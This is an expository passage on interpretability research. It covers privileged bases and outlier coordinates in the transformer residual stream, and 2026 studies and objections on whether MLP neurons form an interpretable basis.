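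Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, a few coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once.

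They also devised a test that needs no threshold. In a space with many dimensions, the coordinates of a random direction look like independent draws from a normal distribution. If an activation vector is a sum of features in random directions, its coordinates should look the same and have a kurtosis of about 3. (ICA measures the kurtosis of one axis over many words, whereas this test measures it over all the coordinates of one token.) The real activations had much higher kurtosis, but after a random rotation it was almost exactly 3. This random-rotation control shows that the given axes of the residual stream are special.

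But high kurtosis doesn't show that the axes are interpretable. Suppose a vector has 1,280 coordinates, of which 1,279 are drawn from a standard normal distribution and one is 20. The outlier raises the kurtosis from 3 to about 74, even if each of the other coordinates is an arbitrary mixture of features. The test can also miss a privileged basis, because normally distributed features would give a kurtosis of 3 on any axes.

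Elhage and colleagues then ruled out two obvious causes of the outliers. The first was LayerNorm, which rescales activations and treats coordinates slightly differently from one another. Replacing it with a version that treats all directions the same left the outliers as extreme as before, or slightly more so. The second was rounding error, which could favour certain coordinates because computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes. But randomly rotating the trained model barely changed its accuracy.

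Next, they trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers, so the layers computed in different coordinates from the stream. The residual stream now had a kurtosis of about 3, and the heavy tails appeared only in the coordinates where the layers computed. In a second model, with a different rotation at every read and write, only slight tails remained. Both models performed as well as the original, so a transformer does not need special coordinates in its residual stream.

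Adam was the most likely remaining cause, although Elhage and colleagues did not prove it. Later experiments support this explanation, because small transformers trained with plain gradient descent did not develop the privileged basis. In other experiments, running Adam in randomly rotated coordinates and changing the attention formula together reduced the kurtosis of the hidden states from 1,657 to 3.1. The optimiser may not be the only cause. Transformers that add each layer's input to its output, as almost all do, also develop activations that are further from a normal distribution than those in versions without these connections.

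Engineers care about outliers because they make it hard to store activations with few bits. For interpretation, outliers show only that the optimiser can make coordinates special for reasons unrelated to meaning. A language model's own embedding table, which Adam also trains, may have such coordinates, even though word2vec training has no comparable cause for them.

### Neurons as readable axes

A transformer's architecture also singles out some axes within its layers. A part of each layer called the MLP multiplies the residual stream by a matrix to get thousands of numbers, applies a non-linear function to them, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return to the residual stream. The numbers in the middle are the neurons.

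For years, most researchers thought the neuron axes were hard to interpret. In a 2023 study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an automated study of a larger model the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that people found the most important principal components of AlexNet, an early image network, easier to interpret than its most important neurons. In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* still described neurons as polysemantic, meaning that each contributes to several features.

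Several studies in 2026 challenged this view. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of features as the atoms of sparse autoencoders, and used them to trace the causes of a model's outputs. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, much like one end of a rotated word axis. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

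The percentage depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalization and treats the offshoots as related, but a stricter judge might count two or three jobs. The percentage should also be compared with a baseline of random directions, because a generous judge might find a common theme in their top examples too.

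Cammarata's experiment with the image network InceptionV1 is more persuasive. The original network had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, and researchers blamed a shortage of neurons. In a version with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, Cammarata found 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons were the only reason the original network mixed unrelated features, improving the architecture should not have helped so much.

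Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. The researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts (7.8%) and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.

This result depends on the choice of axes, which may not be true of labels. After a random rotation, the 4,096 values would be roughly normally distributed, and the largest 7.8% would hold only about 38% of the squared length, so discarding the rest would probably raise the loss much more. A small rise in loss is therefore good evidence that the neuron axes are special, whether or not people can interpret them.

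They also tested descriptions of the neurons written by AI agents. Using a description, a judge model could tell a passage that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy because knowing the topic would often be enough to rule out random text. In a harder test, the judge simulated the neuron's activations token by token. Substituting the simulated values for a disabled neuron undid 73% of the repairable damage. This test covered only strong activations, which had most of the influence on the model.

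Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, studied what a neuron adds to the model's output rather than what activates it. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron adds "John" for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, so it makes the same contribution for inputs that look unrelated. To test such interpretations, Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This explains how a neuron with a confusing list of inputs can still have a clear function, but it does not confirm Cammarata's 90% figure, which concerns inputs.

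They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts usually depend on many neurons, but those neurons tend to represent related concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. When used as directions for steering a model, they worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons need no extra training, so they are useful even where trained methods perform better.

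### Objections to the neuron studies

Tigges and colleagues' result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. The table gives the results for dense models, which have no router.

| Family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
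|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 14,000, 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 31,000, 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 45,000, 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 121,000, 170,000 |

Larger models need more neurons to explain one prediction completely, which makes the explanation longer, but they need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models get larger. The share matters more for whether the basis is privileged, and these figures are less impressive than 7.8%. After a random rotation, the largest 37.9% of values would still hold about 86% of the squared length, and the largest 21.5% would hold about 67%. Without the same test on rotated activations, being able to discard weak neurons in small dense models is therefore much weaker evidence that their axes are special.

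The figure for Qwen3.6 is also low partly because it leaves out an expert that is always active. When inneratom-ai included that expert and ranked all neurons together, the model needed 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. The same may not hold for Qwen3.6, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

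testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different objection, that the results may depend on the texts used. Nonsense, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, or patterns that the model must learn within a prompt could activate neurons in ways that ordinary text does not. This is a reasonable demand, especially for safety work, where unusual inputs matter most. It affects how well the descriptions generalise more than whether the neurons are special axes, since the activation function acts on each neuron whatever the text.

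### Why neurons differ from embedding coordinates

Even if nearly every neuron has a clear meaning, the coordinates of a word embedding need not have one. A neuron computes φ(w·x), where x is the residual stream, w holds the neuron's input weights and φ is the non-linear function. If we rotate the residual stream and the weights together, the result is

φ((wQ)·(xQ)) = φ(w·x).

The neuron's value is the same for every rotation of x, so we can't learn anything about the coordinates of x from the neuron's meaning. Those coordinates are the ones that correspond to a word embedding, because the first contents of a language model's residual stream come from its embedding table.

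Each MLP neuron has a direction in the residual stream, because it always adds a multiple of the same vector. But there are too many of these directions to form a basis. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, while the residual stream has only 4,096 dimensions. The MLP's output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. This has the form of an overcomplete code, which is sparse if few neurons are strongly active.

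Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models that use their full capacity to have superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that the residual stream has a greater need for compression and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. On this view, it makes sense to read MLP neurons one at a time, but a word embedding still needs a rotation or a dictionary because it has no activation function on its coordinates.
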